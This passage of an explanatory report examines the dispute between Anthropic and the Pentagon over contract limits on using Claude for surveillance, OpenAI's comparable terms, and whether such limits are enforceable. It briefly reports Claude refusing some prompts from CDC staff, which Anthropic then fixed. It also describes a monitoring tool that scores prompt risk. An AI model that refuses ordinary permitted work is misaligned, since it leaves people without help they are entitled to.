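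Michael has maintained his position, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are broader than the two the California court described.

### Published terms and classified agreements

A supplier's public rules are a poor guide to what the military may do with its model. Even before the dispute, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Much of what is publicly known about the negotiations over those terms came from the lawsuits.

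In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The policies that Google, OpenAI and xAI publish for ordinary customers therefore provide little information about the versions they supply to the Pentagon.

OpenAI has disclosed more about its terms than most suppliers. It announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and published extracts that allowed use for all lawful purposes. After criticism, it said in early March that it had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance that uses bought personal data.

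As written, the ban in OpenAI's agreement comes close to what Anthropic wanted. Its scope depends largely on the word "intentional", since agencies have often described Americans' data in their bulk collections as unintentionally acquired. Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was writing about a competitor. Outsiders cannot determine what the ban covers from extracts, because another clause in the full agreement could widen or narrow it.

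Anthropic's limit also had gaps. The ACLU and CDT cite a news report that the company had not objected to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. One programme under that law targets nearly 300,000 foreigners and groups abroad and gathers hundreds of millions of communications a year, many of them with Americans. An analyst could use Claude to search them without necessarily breaking a ban on "mass domestic surveillance".

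### Whether suppliers should set limits

A supplier may know things about its model that a buyer does not. In an email in January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Such knowledge is a good reason to listen when a supplier says that its model will misidentify people, but a weaker reason to let the supplier decide how much privacy Americans should have when the model works well.

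On that question, supporters of supplier limits rely more on freedom of contract. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a company may choose what uses it sells a product for, and that a government that dislikes the conditions can buy a different product. That option makes the limit less of an imposition on the government, but it also weakens the protection for the public, because the surveillance can go ahead without Claude if another vendor supplies a model that is nearly as good. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

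Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" having any say over military operations. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president, and another company might impose limits that most voters would hate. Michael also raised a practical problem, saying that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception, which no commander would want to depend on.

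The argument from democracy is less convincing when officials decide in secret what the law allows. After Congress let the government demand records "relevant" to certain investigations, officials secretly interpreted the word to cover records of nearly every phone call in the United States. Voters could not object to that interpretation until Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed it in 2013.

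*Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), by the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, welcomes Anthropic's victory in California but objects to leaving Americans' privacy to closed-door talks between a company and the military. The group wants Congress to write the limits into law. A contract term covers one product and lasts only as long as both sides want the deal, whereas a statute would bind every supplier and every agency. Congress could also require reports on compliance.

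Even a supplier committed to its terms may be unable to tell whether the military is following them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its models were purely contractual. The company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has it. It can train a new model to refuse certain requests, but the Pentagon tests each model before using it and can reject one that refuses too many.

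A term that the supplier cannot enforce may still be useful, because it gives a military lawyer a written reason to say no and an inspector general a standard to check against. But both work for the Pentagon, so enforcement then depends on the institution that the term is supposed to restrain.

### Evidence that the terms changed anything

No public document appears to describe a case in which Anthropic's surveillance limit stopped the Pentagon from doing something. Three incidents come closest, but none is good evidence that it did.

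In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The refusals came from safeguards in the product, which, unlike contract terms, can block a request directly.

Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The appeals court counted this in the Pentagon's favour. In the California case, however, neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop the operation.

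The third is a news report, *White House officials reportedly frustrated by Anthropic’s law enforcement AI limits*. The reported frustration suggests that the terms have hindered officials at least sometimes. But the report concerns law enforcement, so it provides little evidence about military intelligence.

The terms clearly affected which company's model the Pentagon wanted to use, but they did not immediately end its use of Claude. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

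The Pentagon may have better evidence. The government version of Claude has a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, but an inspector general probably could, if the Pentagon has kept them. Comparing the highest-scoring prompts with the contract would show whether staff had tried to use Claude to surveil Americans, and whether the terms had made any difference.
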